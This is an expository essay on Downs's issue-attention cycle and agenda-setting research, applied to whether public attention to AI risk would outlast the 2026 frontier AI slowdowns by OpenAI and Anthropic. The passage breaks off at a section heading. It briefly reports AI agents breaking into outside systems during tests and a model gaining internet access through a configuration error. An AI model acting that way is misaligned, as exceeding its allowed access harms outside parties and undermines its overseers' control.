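# The issue-attention cycle and whether public interest in AI risk would outlast a slowdown

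## The question and how public attention is measured

The American economist Anthony Downs proposed the issue-attention cycle in 1972 to explain how public interest in social problems rises and falls. In his theory, a problem that has existed for some time suddenly alarms the public, people realize what they would have to give up to solve it, and interest then declines while much of the problem remains. Researchers have since tested the theory on many issues, especially environmental ones.

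Whether the theory also fits artificial intelligence became a practical question in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately held back some of their own work. Both companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development, whether a company chooses it or a government requires it.

The main argument for a slowdown is technical. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, argued that safety work needs time to catch up with risks such as cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control over AI systems. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because nobody had a good answer to what researchers would do with the extra time, since the models of that period were too weak for them to learn much about the dangers.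 In his view, researchers could learn a lot from the models available by 2026.

He also gave a political reason. Society must have a say in how people use the technology, he wrote, and a slower pace would bring "more time for the necessary public deliberations". His question about the researchers of 2023 also applies to the public. The extra time is useful only if people keep paying attention. Someone who stops following AI in January and is asked to vote on it in December may know no more than before, despite having had eleven extra months.

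One prediction is that a slowdown would prolong public engagement. A company that holds back its product gives up money or a lead over its rivals, which gives people a reason to take the risk seriously. Journalists, teachers and legislators would also have a chance to catch up with a subject that had been changing every few weeks. If this prediction is right, attention to AI risk should last for most of the slowdown, and more people should have a considered view at the end than at the start.

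The rival prediction is that public attention would fade before the slowdown ended. New models and new accidents keep AI in the news, and a slowdown should produce fewer of both. It may also reassure people that somebody is dealing with the problem. Meanwhile, rising prices, wars and elections would take up some of the time people have for public affairs. If this is right, the slowdown would end with the hard choices still unmade and fewer people paying attention.

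Whether public interest would outlast a slowdown depends largely on how long the slowdown lasts. Anthropic's delay of November 2026 is to last at least six weeks. In his first essay, Amodei wrote of gaining "an extra year or two". Eli Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years. Public interest that fades over about a year would easily outlast a six-week delay but would cover only the start of the many years Lifland describes.

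### Attention, concern and informed opinion

People who say the public "cares about" AI risk can mean several things, and the two predictions are easy to confuse unless those meanings are kept separate.

Attention, which pollsters call salience, is how much an issue occupies a public, a news outlet or a government at a given time. Concern is how worried people say they are about an issue when asked, whether or not they otherwise think about it. An informed opinion is a stable view based on relevant facts, held by someone who accepts the drawbacks of what they favour.

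Suppose a school bus driver tells a telephone pollster that she worries a great deal about people losing control of advanced AI. She is sincere, but she hadn't thought about the subject for weeks before the call, doesn't read about it, and won't consider it when she votes. She is concerned about AI but pays little attention to it. She may not have an informed opinion either. If the pollster then asked whether she would accept a slower search for new medicines in return for a slowdown, she might change her answer or realize she had never considered the question.

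A slowdown could affect attention, concern and informed opinion differently. Concern might stay high for years while attention collapsed. People with an informed opinion might keep it through a long period of hardly thinking about AI, in which case a fall in attention would do less harm than it seems to.

### What the measures catch and what they miss

Nobody observes attention directly. Researchers infer it from what people tell pollsters, what news outlets publish and what people type into search engines.

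The oldest survey measure is an open-ended question. For decades, the American polling firm Gallup has asked people to name the most important problem facing the country today, without offering a list of answers. Because respondents have to think of an answer themselves, the question comes close to measuring what is on their minds, and the long run of polls lets researchers compare decades. Its weakness is that issues compete for a small number of answers. The share of people who name AI can fall because petrol has become more expensive, even if people think about AI as much as before. The word "today" also discourages people from naming harms they expect later, which is a particular problem for measuring concern about AI risk.

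Small issues barely register on this question. In a poll of 1,000 people, a rise from 1% to 2% means ten more people named the issue, and chance could produce a change of that size. Public concern about an issue can therefore grow considerably before it shows up reliably in answers to the open question. Polling firms also have to sort the answers into categories, and one firm might count "robots taking our jobs" under unemployment while another counts it under AI.

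Pollsters can instead name issues one at a time and ask how important or worrying each one is. The issues then don't compete with each other, so pollsters get usable figures even for those that few people would raise themselves. But because the interviewer brings up each issue and respondents can call all of them very important, these ratings measure concern far better than attention. The bus driver gives the top rating to AI, prices, crime and schools, and her answers do not show which of these she ever thinks about.

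In a third method, people choose one issue from a list. This forces a choice, as the open question does, and makes the answers easy to count, but the result depends on the list. People cannot choose AI if it isn't listed, and listing it will lead some to choose it who would never have thought of it unprompted, which lowers the shares of the other issues. Someone who fears losing work to AI has to decide between "AI" and "jobs" if both are listed. Two polls with different lists are poor evidence of change over time, and older lists probably omitted a newer issue such as AI.

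News counts don't require interviews. A researcher picks a set of outlets and search terms, then counts the matching stories by week or month. The counts cost little to produce, go back years, and can show a rise within a day of the event that caused it. However, they measure what editors chose to publish and don't show whether anyone read it.

Search terms can also mislead. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes Anthropic's share listing of 19 November 2026 as the largest in history, at $81.3 billion. A count of stories mentioning Anthropic that month would combine reports on the share price with reports on the training delay the company announced eleven days later, and only the delay has much to do with AI risk. Reprints inflate the totals too. When OpenAI reported in October that it had restarted training, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier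 AI training after security overhaul* (2026) carried a Reuters report, while The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* carried one from the Indian agency ANI. One company statement can enter a database as dozens of stories. A careful count excludes duplicates and gives AI stories as a share of all stories, because news outlets' total output also changes.

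Search volume is a more direct measure of the audience's interest, because people choose what to search for. The usual source is Google Trends, a free service that reports a term's share of all searches in a place and period, rather than the number of searches. It sets the highest point to 100 and scales the rest to match. One very large spike therefore makes the rest of the chart look flat, and a week that scored 60 on one chart may score 15 on another that covers a longer period. The data also do not show why people searched. A student writing an essay, an investor and a frightened parent may all type the same words. Someone who already follows the subject through a newsletter may never search for it, and the data leave out questions that people ask a chatbot.

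These measures can diverge. During a slowdown, for example, people might keep rating AI risk as very worrying while mentions in the open question, news stories and searches all decline. That would fit the second prediction, because concern would have lasted while attention faded. A researcher who looked only at the ratings would miss the change. None of the five measures captures informed opinion. To measure that, pollsters have to interview the same people more than once, test what they know, and ask them to choose between options that each have drawbacks.

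### What a slowdown can mean

The smallest kind of slowdown is a delay by one company, which decides what to hold back and for how long, and can end the delay when it likes. Anthropic announced two such delays in November 2026. The first was a later start for its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports the second, an experimental 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable.

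Outsiders cannot easily check a delay of this kind. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a critical personal blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company's products kept appearing on schedule. Amodei's remedy is what he calls embedded evaluators, people from an independent organisation who work inside the company with much the same access as its employees and check whether it keeps its commitments. People who use Claude at work would notice no difference during the delay, so they would know of it only from reading about it.

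An industry agreement would go further, with companies in democratic countries settling on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Amodei accepts that some forms of this coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. He still wants companies to start on voluntary standards without waiting for legislation because "passing laws can take time", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him. He had made the same complaint at greater length in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

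A law would bind every company it covers, including those that would prefer to race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined US legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. According to UA.News, he wants the law to forbid companies to train or deploy models above a certain capability level without adequate safeguards, and he prefers this to capping the computing power they use to make models more capable. He also suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to improve the next ones. Governments could also make an international agreement. Lifland favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown.

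A pause is a slowdown in which some defined activity, such as training new frontier models, stops for a time. Amodei rejects the word for his own proposals. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and says he wants to slow down enough to proceed safely. Others have still described Anthropic's delay as a pause, so when a poll asks about "a pause", one respondent may think of six weeks and another of a worldwide ban.

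### The slowdown steps of 2026

The steps below followed a summer in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into outside systems during tests.

- 18 August: OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) limits the pause to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on the latest models that the company meant to release. The largest planned run of this type was still on hold at that date, while smaller training runs went on.
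- By 2 September: Anthropic said that it too had paused training of unreleased models, for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.
- 12 September: Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay links to the website of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which was therefore public by then. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier.
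- About 20 September: OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet through a configuration error. The date follows from OpenAI's statement, which The Tribune quotes, that training resumed 11 days after the pause began.
- 1 October: OpenAI restarted that training. It made the restart public on 23 October, as The Straits Times reported.
- 30 November: Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

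*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key paragraph of the November essay. In it, Amodei says the delay is meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It is also meant to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. He adds that no incident prompted the decision. The delay is only partial. UA.News notes that smaller-scale research continues inside the company. Anthropic may extend the delay if the security work is not far enough along by January.

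The announcement may not have been the first disclosure. The techtrenches.dev post reports that Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of "more than a month" in pretraining a new model, in a share prospectus filed on 26 October. If so, the delay had been public for five weeks before an essay by the chief executive drew news coverage to it.

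## Downs's five stages and the tests of them

Around 1970, Americans became much more interested in pollution, although the air and rivers had not changed nearly as fast. In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) concluded that attention to a problem follows its own pattern, whether or not the problem is getting worse. He wanted to know how long attention would last, because a brief burst rarely creates enough political pressure for effective change.

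Downs described a cycle of five stages. The length of each stage depends on the issue, but he thought the stages almost always came in the same order.

### The five stages

In the pre-problem stage, a bad social condition exists and some experts or interest groups are already alarmed, but most people pay it little attention. Downs thought conditions were usually far worse at this point than when the public took an interest, and he gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples. A dramatic series of events often ends this stage, as the riots in American cities did between 1965 and 1967. Downs wrote that the public might also become alarmed "for other reasons", but he didn't list them, so the theory can't predict which neglected problem people will notice next, or when.

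The second stage is alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. People suddenly become worried about the problem but are confident that the country can solve it fairly soon. Downs attributed this confidence partly to the pressure on American politicians to claim that every problem has a solution, and partly to an American habit of treating problems as obstacles outside the structure of society that enough effort will remove. Few people expect to give anything up at this stage, and their enthusiasm weakens as they find out what they would lose.

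That discovery is the third stage, realizing the cost of significant progress. A real solution would take a lot of money and sacrifices from large groups of people. The public also starts to see that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions. Cars, for example, cause traffic jams and smog, but they also let people go where they like, and Americans kept buying them. People tend to assume at first that new technology will remove the harm and leave the benefit, and sometimes it can. Downs thought technology could rarely do this for the most pressing social problems, because they usually involved one group exploiting another or denying it something.

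The third stage turns almost unnoticed into the fourth, in which intense public interest gradually declines. For example, a commuter who signed a petition for clean air might learn that cleaner air would mean driving less. She might then decide that nothing will ever change, avoid the subject because it threatens her way of life, or get bored with it. Downs thought most people felt some mixture of these reactions. By this time another problem has usually reached the stage of alarmed discovery, and its novelty attracts the attention that the old one is losing.

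According to Downs, news outlets speed up the decline by changing the subject once they notice that a problem is threatening many and boring even more people (quoted in Fortunato and Penteado's 2018 Brazilian review of the theory, *A visibilidade de desastres ecológicos no século XXI*).

In the last stage, the post-problem stage, the issue gets less attention, or gets it only in short bursts. Programmes and agencies that the government created when interest was highest almost always survive. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up for the "War on Poverty", which was still running after poverty had faded as a public issue. Interest may also return for a while, or part of the old problem may become attached to a new one. For these reasons Downs expected a problem that had been through the cycle to receive more attention on average than one the public had never discovered.

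### Which problems follow the cycle

Downs was not consistent about how widely the cycle applied. He wrote in one place that it influenced most key domestic problems and in another that not all major social problems go through it, as Peters and Hogwood (1985) point out in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. He did give three conditions for identifying the problems that generally would.

The first is that most people do not suffer from the problem nearly as much as some minority does. Downs's examples include poverty, crime, drug addiction and unemployment. Each affected millions of Americans, but usually less than 15% of the population, so most people had nothing in their own lives to keep reminding them of it.

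The arrangements behind the problem must also bring significant benefits to a majority or a powerful minority. For example, American law at the time prevented governments from spending motor-fuel taxes on public transport. Car owners and the highway lobby gained from that rule, while poor people in cities went without the buses and trains they badly needed. Those who benefit have a reason to stop thinking about the problem.

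Finally, the problem is not exciting in itself, or has stopped being exciting. Television showed the city riots every night, and people followed them. When the riots ended, or the networks covered them less intensively, interest in the underlying problems fell sharply. Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide to the theory, quotes Downs's explanation that much of the public consumes news "as a form of entertainment". A story about housing policy has to compete with everything else people could watch that evening.

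### Why Downs expected the environment to fade slowly

By 1972, in Downs's judgment, the environment was well into the third stage and had begun to enter the fourth. He predicted that it would reach the post-problem stage eventually, but not soon. Fortunato and Penteado list his five reasons:

- Pollution, especially of the air, was more visible and more threatening than most social problems.
- It threatened almost everyone, rather than a minority.
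- People could blame a small group of rich and powerful "villains" and demand that they change.
- Companies had started to earn money by fighting pollution, which gave them an interest in keeping the subject alive.
- "Improving the environment" was such a vague phrase that groups with quite different aims could all campaign for it.

The first two reasons are, in effect, that the environment did not fully meet his own conditions. The third matters because people who can blame somebody else can put off thinking about their own behaviour. Comparing two later issues, Simonpoli argues that people can direct their anger about climate change at the fossil fuel industry, but no small group is responsible for racism in the United States, so most people cannot demand a remedy without facing some change themselves.

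Fortunato and Penteado think Downs's prediction about the environment failed, because more than four decades later environmental stories still appeared in the news every day and governments had signed dozens of laws and treaties. But polls in which people named the country's main problems suggest that public interest did decline. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* describes Harris polls that asked people to name the two or three biggest problems they wanted the president or Congress to do something about. The share naming pollution or ecology dropped sharply after 1970, faster than Downs had predicted, and the decline may have begun before his article came out.

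Both observations can be correct, because attention to pollution fell while concern about it lasted. *Public opinion on the environment*, a later article in Resources, found that large majorities of Americans in every social group were deeply committed to a healthy environment, although most had turned their attention elsewhere. They were content to leave the details to their representatives, and most knew little about the arguments for and against particular laws.

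### A test on government organisations

Downs relied on his own impressions rather than measurements of attention. Peters and Hogwood looked for the cycle in the records of the US federal government. They reasoned that a government often creates an office to deal with a problem it takes up, and that doing so usually requires a law or similar act that researchers can date. They used the *United States Government Manual* to identify 2,071 changes in federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982. They recorded whether each change created a new organisation, replaced an existing one or abolished one, and grouped the changes by policy area and decade.

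Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Agriculture and commerce peaked in the 1930s, when the government was trying to end the Depression. Defence peaked in the 1940s, welfare in the 1960s and energy in the 1970s. Some peaks were much sharper than others. An even spread across the five periods would put 20% of an area's changes in each. The environment had 67% of its changes in the last period, but natural resources had 29%, only slightly more than the 26% it had in the 1930s.

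Peters and Hogwood also tested Downs's claim that attention never falls all the way back. In five policy areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. But their first period covers less than seven years and their last more than twelve, so more changes could accumulate in the last. When their figures are converted to changes per year, activity after the peak was still higher in defence, international affairs and welfare. It was lower in transportation, at about 1.8 changes a year compared with 2.2 before the peak, and in housing, which they left out of the average. Their evidence supports Downs in some areas of government but is too mixed to support a general rule.

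Peters and Hogwood then compared the government's record with answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem. The answers came from 79 polls between 1935 and 1981 and covered 12 of the policy areas. Government activity peaked in the same decade as public attention in seven areas and a decade later in four. The government's peak came first only in social welfare. This fits the idea that officials respond to public attention, although Peters and Hogwood call the result tentative because decades are a coarse measure. Public interest that lasted two years would look the same in their data as interest that lasted eight.

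Their article raises a question Downs left open, whether people realize the cost before or after the government acts. If they realize it beforehand, they may lose interest before any law passes. If they realize it only when a new law starts to affect them, the agencies already exist and will not disappear just because the public is bored.

Peters and Hogwood also found a limit to the theory. People cannot ignore wars and energy crises while they last, so nobody could have expected the public to lose interest in the Second World War out of boredom.

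### Tests on news coverage

Many later tests of the cycle count news stories, whose exact dates let researchers follow an issue month by month. Climate change was an early subject. According to Fortunato and Penteado, McComas and Shanahan (1999) studied climate coverage in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from 1980 to 1995 and found a cycle, but explained it by the way journalists turn events into dramatic stories. They criticized Downs for looking only at the characteristics of the issue itself. Fortunato and Penteado consider this unfair because Downs did discuss the media's role.

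*Constructing climate change* covers a decade of stories in five national American newspapers. It describes three phases rather than Downs's five. The phases differed in the sources reporters quoted and how they presented the subject.

The pattern is weaker outside the United States. Between 1987 and 1997, American newspaper coverage of global warming followed a recognizable Downs cycle, which was much harder to see in French coverage. French journalists tied their stories more closely to particular events and to international relations, and presented a narrower range of views. The American papers emphasized conflict between scientists and politicians. Downs wrote about American domestic issues and linked the euphoric stage to American optimism, so the French coverage does not refute him. But it suggests that journalists' habits help shape the cycle, and that the cycle might not occur in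 a country with a different press.

Petersen (2009) applied the theory to international terrorism. Fortunato and Penteado report that she searched *The New York Times* from 2001 to 2007 and found that the coverage fitted the five stages. She suggested amending the theory to say that interest declines partly because the news is full of conflicting opinions about the problem, and not only because people realize what a solution would cost.

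The strongest evidence against Downs comes from Canada, where Daw and colleagues (2013) examined 20 years of newspaper stories about how to pay for medicines. They chose the subject because it seemed to meet all three of Downs's conditions, so the cycle should have appeared there if it appeared anywhere. They found alarm, talk of costs and declining interest all at the same time.

*Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (Ahmed, 2026) shows how the amount of coverage and its tone can move in opposite directions. The study covers 403 measles headlines from seven English-language newspapers in Bangladesh, which had its worst measles outbreak in two decades that year. A language model classified the headlines by tone and emphasis. On a sample of 153, its labels for emphasis matched the human coders' final judgment 93% of the time.

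Only seven of the headlines dated from before 2026. The monthly number rose from 32 in March to 172 in May and fell back to 32 in June. New cases peaked in the second week of May at an average of 1,277 a day and fell to 981 a day by mid-June. Yet the share of headlines that stressed the danger kept rising, from 44% in March to 69% in May and 84% in June. Reassuring headlines peaked in April, when the government launched an emergency vaccination campaign, and had almost vanished by June.

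Ahmed's explanation is that the tone of the coverage followed total deaths, which can only go up, rather than new cases. This is plausible, but the study's design makes the result look stronger than it is. The study counted any headline that gave a number of cases or deaths as stressing the danger, even if the wording was neutral. The June figure rests on only 32 headlines, and the archive had not yet saved all of that month's pages, which also exaggerates the fall in coverage. Cases had dropped by less than a quarter, so the outbreak was far from over.

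In Downs's third stage, people discover how much they would have to give up to solve a problem. Ahmed sees this stage in the growing emphasis on danger, but the headlines were about the harm the disease had already done. Vaccinating children does not require most people to give up anything comparable to their cars. The study shows that alarming coverage can continue after a threat begins to ease, but it does not test whether people lose interest when they learn what a solution would require of them.

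### Criticisms and replies

Critics have said that Downs described too many stages, and both the Canadian study and the three phases of American climate coverage support them. A defender could drop the exact number, since Downs himself wrote that the third stage changed almost imperceptibly into the fourth. That would leave intact his central idea, that the cost of a solution drives people away, but the tests leave this idea the most uncertain. Counts of news stories or government offices can show that attention rose and fell but not why, since boredom alone would produce the same curve. To find out whether the cost drives people away, researchers would have to follow the same people and compare those who learned about the cost with those who did not.

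A second criticism is that Downs treated each issue too much in isolation, although attention to one can raise or suppress attention to another. He did say that a new problem pushes out an old one and that parts of an old problem can become attached to a new one, but he offered no way to tell which would happen.

The cycle also doesn't fit issues that keep people's attention well. News coverage of sustainable development rose in steps and did not fall back to its earlier level. Climate change went through several cycles, and coverage of it was higher in 2010 than in 1996 in every country in one international comparison. Thøgersen (2006), who counted stories about organic food in Denmark's largest newspaper, agreed that attention rarely stays on one subject for long but thought that environmental issues had lasted better than Downs expected. Defenders can fairly reply that Downs predicted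 occasional revivals and a higher level of attention after the peak, but this makes the theory hard to disprove. If declines and revivals both confirm the cycle, only an issue that stayed at its peak for decades would count against it, and even then Downs could say that the decline would not come soon.

Howlett (2000) objected that the cycle is really a straight line of stages, that Downs was vague about which problems it covered, and that no study had found any evidence for it. Fortunato and Penteado accept that Downs was vague but cite several studies that did find evidence, including the one by McComas and Shanahan. They also say they found no work showing that problems receive more attention after the cycle than before it, but Peters and Hogwood had published partial support for that claim in 1985.

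Their own main objection is that Downs never defined an issue. He moved between air pollution, ecology and "environmental quality" as if they were the same thing. They think the cycle works only when an issue has clear limits in time and place and involves identifiable people. Their example is the 2014 water shortage in São Paulo, when the city began to use the last reserves of its Cantareira reservoirs. The shortage suddenly filled the news, residents demanded action, and people then learned how much it would cost to repair the pipes and find new water sources. By the second half of 2015 the subject had largely disappeared from the headlines. "The environment" has no such limits, since a new oil spill or drought can always revive it.

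### Whether AI risk meets the three conditions

"AI risk" is a broad label like "the environment", covering break-ins by AI agents, bioterrorism, loss of control over AI systems and more. If Fortunato and Penteado are right, a single break-in is likely to go through the whole cycle within months, while AI risk in general could return to the news each time something new goes wrong. Downs's conditions still help to show what might sustain or weaken attention to the subject.

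AI risk meets the first condition for now, because most people are not suffering from it. The AI agents that broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026 did not affect most people, and the outcomes that worry Amodei most have not happened. In one way AI risk fits the condition better than poverty does, because poor people keep thinking about poverty after everyone else has stopped, while a future catastrophe has no victims yet to remind the public of it.

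Public interest in AI risk might fade slowly for two reasons. First, the worst outcomes would threaten nearly everyone, which was one of Downs's reasons for expecting interest in the environment to fade slowly. But people cannot see whether an AI model is safe, as they could see and smell smog. Second, if AI put a large part of the workforce out of a job, many people would think about it every day, though they might think mostly about their wages and not about loss of control.

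AI risk largely meets the condition about benefits too. AI companies and their investors profit from rapid progress, and people who use the models at work would wait longer for better ones under a slowdown. But unlike the car owners who opposed spending on buses they did not need, the people who profit from AI would be among the victims if anyone lost control of it, which gives them some reason to accept a slowdown.

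How much people would have to give up also depends on how long a slowdown lasts. Ordinary users would give up almost nothing in a six-week delay, so few would have a reason to stop paying attention. The slowdown of many years that Lifland has in mind could mean giving up new medicines and higher incomes, and people would notice. If safety research made the models safe enough during a short slowdown, the public could avoid most of that sacrifice. Downs thought people too readily expect this kind of technical solution.

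AI risk also has some of the other features that Downs thought would help the environment hold public attention. A handful of companies build frontier AI, which gives the public somebody to blame, although they are unusual targets for blame because some of their chief executives are also asking for a slower pace. "AI safety" is also vague enough for groups with different aims to support it, from parents worried about chatbots to officials worried about bioweapons.

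The condition about excitement is the most doubtful. AI agents that break into other people's computers make a dramatic story, so AI risk did not meet this condition in the summer of 2026. But Downs included problems that have stopped being exciting, and AI risk could become one after a successful slowdown. Work during a slowdown is largely improving security, testing models and checking whether companies keep their promises, which is hard to make interesting on television. If serious accidents continued anyway, AI risk would be closer to the wars and energy crises that Peters and Hogwood set apart, and attention would probably last as long as the accidents did.

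## How events and news coverage raise attention

Downs thought that a dramatic series of events usually brings a neglected problem to public attention. Few people witness such events themselves, so what they know depends largely on which stories editors run and how prominently. News coverage also influences which issues people think are important, an effect researchers call agenda-setting. Agenda-setting is narrower than persuasion. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often failed to tell people what to think but was "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

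### The Chapel Hill study

McCombs and Shaw tested Cohen's remark on the 1968 presidential campaign in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. They published the result, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, in 1972, the same year as Downs's article. Between 18 September and 6 October, interviewers questioned 100 people picked at random from the voter lists of five precincts. The researchers included only voters who had not firmly decided on a candidate, because these seemed the most open to campaign news. Each voter named the issues they considered key, regardless of what the candidates were talking about.

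Meanwhile, the researchers collected the town's political news from the nine sources that supplied almost all of it. These were four newspapers from nearby Durham and Raleigh, *The New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the evening news on NBC and CBS. They measured how much coverage each of five issues received: foreign policy, law and order, government finances, public welfare and civil rights. They also separated major stories from minor ones, counting a television story as major if it lasted at least 45 seconds or was one of the first three in the broadcast.

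The issues that got the most coverage were also the ones voters named most often. The correlation was 0.967 for major stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match. But both figures are based on only five issues, and two of them, foreign policy and law and order, made up at least 70% of the issue coverage of each party. If voters also named those two far more often than the rest, the correlation would be high even if coverage of the other three didn't match how often voters named them.

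McCombs and Shaw also checked whether people noticed only the news about their own side. They looked separately at the 45 voters who leaned towards a candidate. In 18 of 24 comparisons, these voters' priorities were closer to the news as a whole than to the news about their preferred party. Voters who preferred different candidates seem to have taken their list of issues from the same general coverage.

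All this evidence came from the same few weeks, so nobody could tell whether coverage or concern had changed first. Editors may have shaped the voters' priorities, or they may have covered what they knew their readers cared about. Both groups may also have been reacting to the same war and the same crimes.

McCombs and Shaw accepted that the correlations did not prove agenda-setting, but they thought the other explanations less likely. Few voters could observe a presidential campaign except through the news. Five of the nine sources were national and none was based in Chapel Hill, so their editors were unlikely to be adjusting coverage to suit its residents. The argument that voters depended on the news is less convincing for issues that people experienced directly. A family whose son was in Vietnam did not need a newspaper to make foreign policy seem important. The argument is more convincing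 for a subject such as loss of control over AI systems, which almost nobody has experienced.

### Coverage and real conditions

*The Issues of the Sixties* (1973), by G. Ray Funkhouser, compared American coverage of the decade's major issues with public opinion and with the conditions behind those issues. If editors and the public were simply reacting to events, coverage should rise when a problem gets worse and fall when it gets better. Funkhouser disputed the common assumption that the news gives a useful picture of what is going on. In a companion article that year, *Trends in Media Coverage of the Issues of the ′60s*, he concluded that prominent issues did not necessarily deserve attention at the time they received it.

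This weakens the idea that events alone explain the Chapel Hill result. Editors may still have been following their audience, since readers can lose interest in a problem that is still getting worse. The comparison also needs a reasonable measure of the problem, such as the number of crimes or soldiers killed. Researchers could count break-ins by AI agents, but they have no agreed measure of how likely a future catastrophe is, so they would struggle to show that coverage of AI risk was too high or too low.

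### An experiment with real news outlets

Changing news coverage at random is the best way to find out whether it causes public discussion. King, Schneer and White (2017) spent nearly five years persuading news organisations to let them do this for *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*. They recruited 48 mostly small outlets, and 33 took part in the final experiment.

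For each trial, the researchers chose one of 11 broad policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs. A group of two to five outlets agreed on a narrower subject within that area, and each prepared an article on it. For technology policy, for example, the articles might all be about what Uber drivers thought of driverless cars. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news on the subject and tossed a coin to decide which week the outlets would publish. The other week served as the comparison.

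Choosing the week by coin flip avoided the problem that McCombs and Shaw had faced. Editors could not time the articles to match their readers' interests, and a surprise event was equally likely to fall in either week. Any consistent difference between the two sets of weeks would therefore come from the articles.

The researchers ran 35 trials between October 2014 and March 2016 and counted Twitter posts about the whole policy area, including posts unrelated to the articles' narrower subject. On the first day, the articles increased the number of posts by 19.4%. Over the week, they produced 13,166 extra posts on average, which King and colleagues describe as an increase of about 62.7% relative to one day's volume, or 10.4% relative to the whole week's. The number of people posting rose by 23.9% on the first day, so the extra posts did not come only from the same people posting more. The effect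 was about the same for men and women, for Democrats and Republicans, and in every region of the country.

These are large effects for a few articles in small publications, but the estimate is imprecise. The researchers' rough range runs from about zero to twice the estimate, with values near the middle most likely. Many of the outlets were left-leaning magazines, such as *The Nation* and *Ms.*, and the trials took place in quiet weeks. A bigger outlet might have a bigger effect. When *The New York Times* reported that fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, could affect drinking water, posts about water quality rose by more than 300% for a day. But that story was not part of a randomised trial, so other causes are harder to rule out.

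The experiment provides no evidence that news coverage creates lasting attention. The extra discussion shrank during the week and had disappeared by about the sixth day, when daily views of the articles had fallen by 95.7%. The design depended on the effect being short, because interest left over from the first week's articles would have raised the number of posts in the second. The researchers tested one group of articles at a time, so their results cannot show whether months of repeated coverage would build lasting attention. Posting is also an incomplete measure of attention, since many people follow an issue without writing about it in public.

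One round of stories about an AI company delaying its next model might therefore keep people talking for a few days. For the subject to stay prominent through a year-long slowdown, reporters would probably need a steady supply of new things to write about.

News coverage may still leave people better informed after they stop discussing a topic. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments run with Focus Online, a large German news site, on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity, each with more than 3,000 participants. The researchers randomly varied whether people saw true or false news. This had a large effect on people's factual beliefs but almost none on their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term. The result fits Cohen's remark, but sponsored articles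 on the same site, which anyone could pay for, affected factual knowledge nearly as much as the editors' own stories did.

### Focusing events

Attention often rises much faster when something goes wrong. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, such as oil spills, nuclear accidents, hurricanes and earthquakes. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it causes harm or reveals that worse harm is possible. Officials and the public learn about it at almost the same time, so officials cannot easily deal with it before others start asking questions.

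Harm does not always lead people to demand a change in policy. *Issue Framing, Agenda-Setting, and Environmental Discourse* (Guber and Bosso, 2012) describes how a bad condition becomes a public problem only when people stop blaming it on accident or fate and see it as something humans caused and could prevent. In the late 1970s, residents of Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York, had unusual numbers of birth defects and other illnesses. Activists argued that toxic waste leaking from barrels buried under the neighbourhood was the cause, rather than bad luck, which gave people somebody to blame and a remedy to demand.

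Birkland also found that an event has more effect when organised groups are ready to use it. After an oil spill, environmental organisations can immediately campaign for rules they already wanted. Far fewer groups campaign about earthquakes, so a damaging earthquake may get a lot of coverage but create little pressure for new policies.

Campaigners sometimes help to produce the event. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, describe a case from 2000. The American environmentalist Larry Bohlen suspected that StarLink, a genetically modified corn that regulators had approved only for animals, was getting into human food, where it might cause allergic reactions. A coalition of campaign groups paid a laboratory to test some taco shells, and it found StarLink in them. Bohlen then searched a newspaper database for a reporter who might be interested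 and took the story to Marc Kaufman of *The Washington Post*.

Kaufman's story appeared on 18 September. Four days later, Kraft recalled its taco shells nationwide, and other companies later recalled millions of boxes of similar products. The corn's developer, Aventis, dismissed senior managers in its crop division and faced estimated losses of $100 million. StarLink had many of the features of an effective focusing event, including a clear culprit and an organised campaign. Yet polls found little or no effect on public attention, and regulation changed only slightly.

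### Media storms

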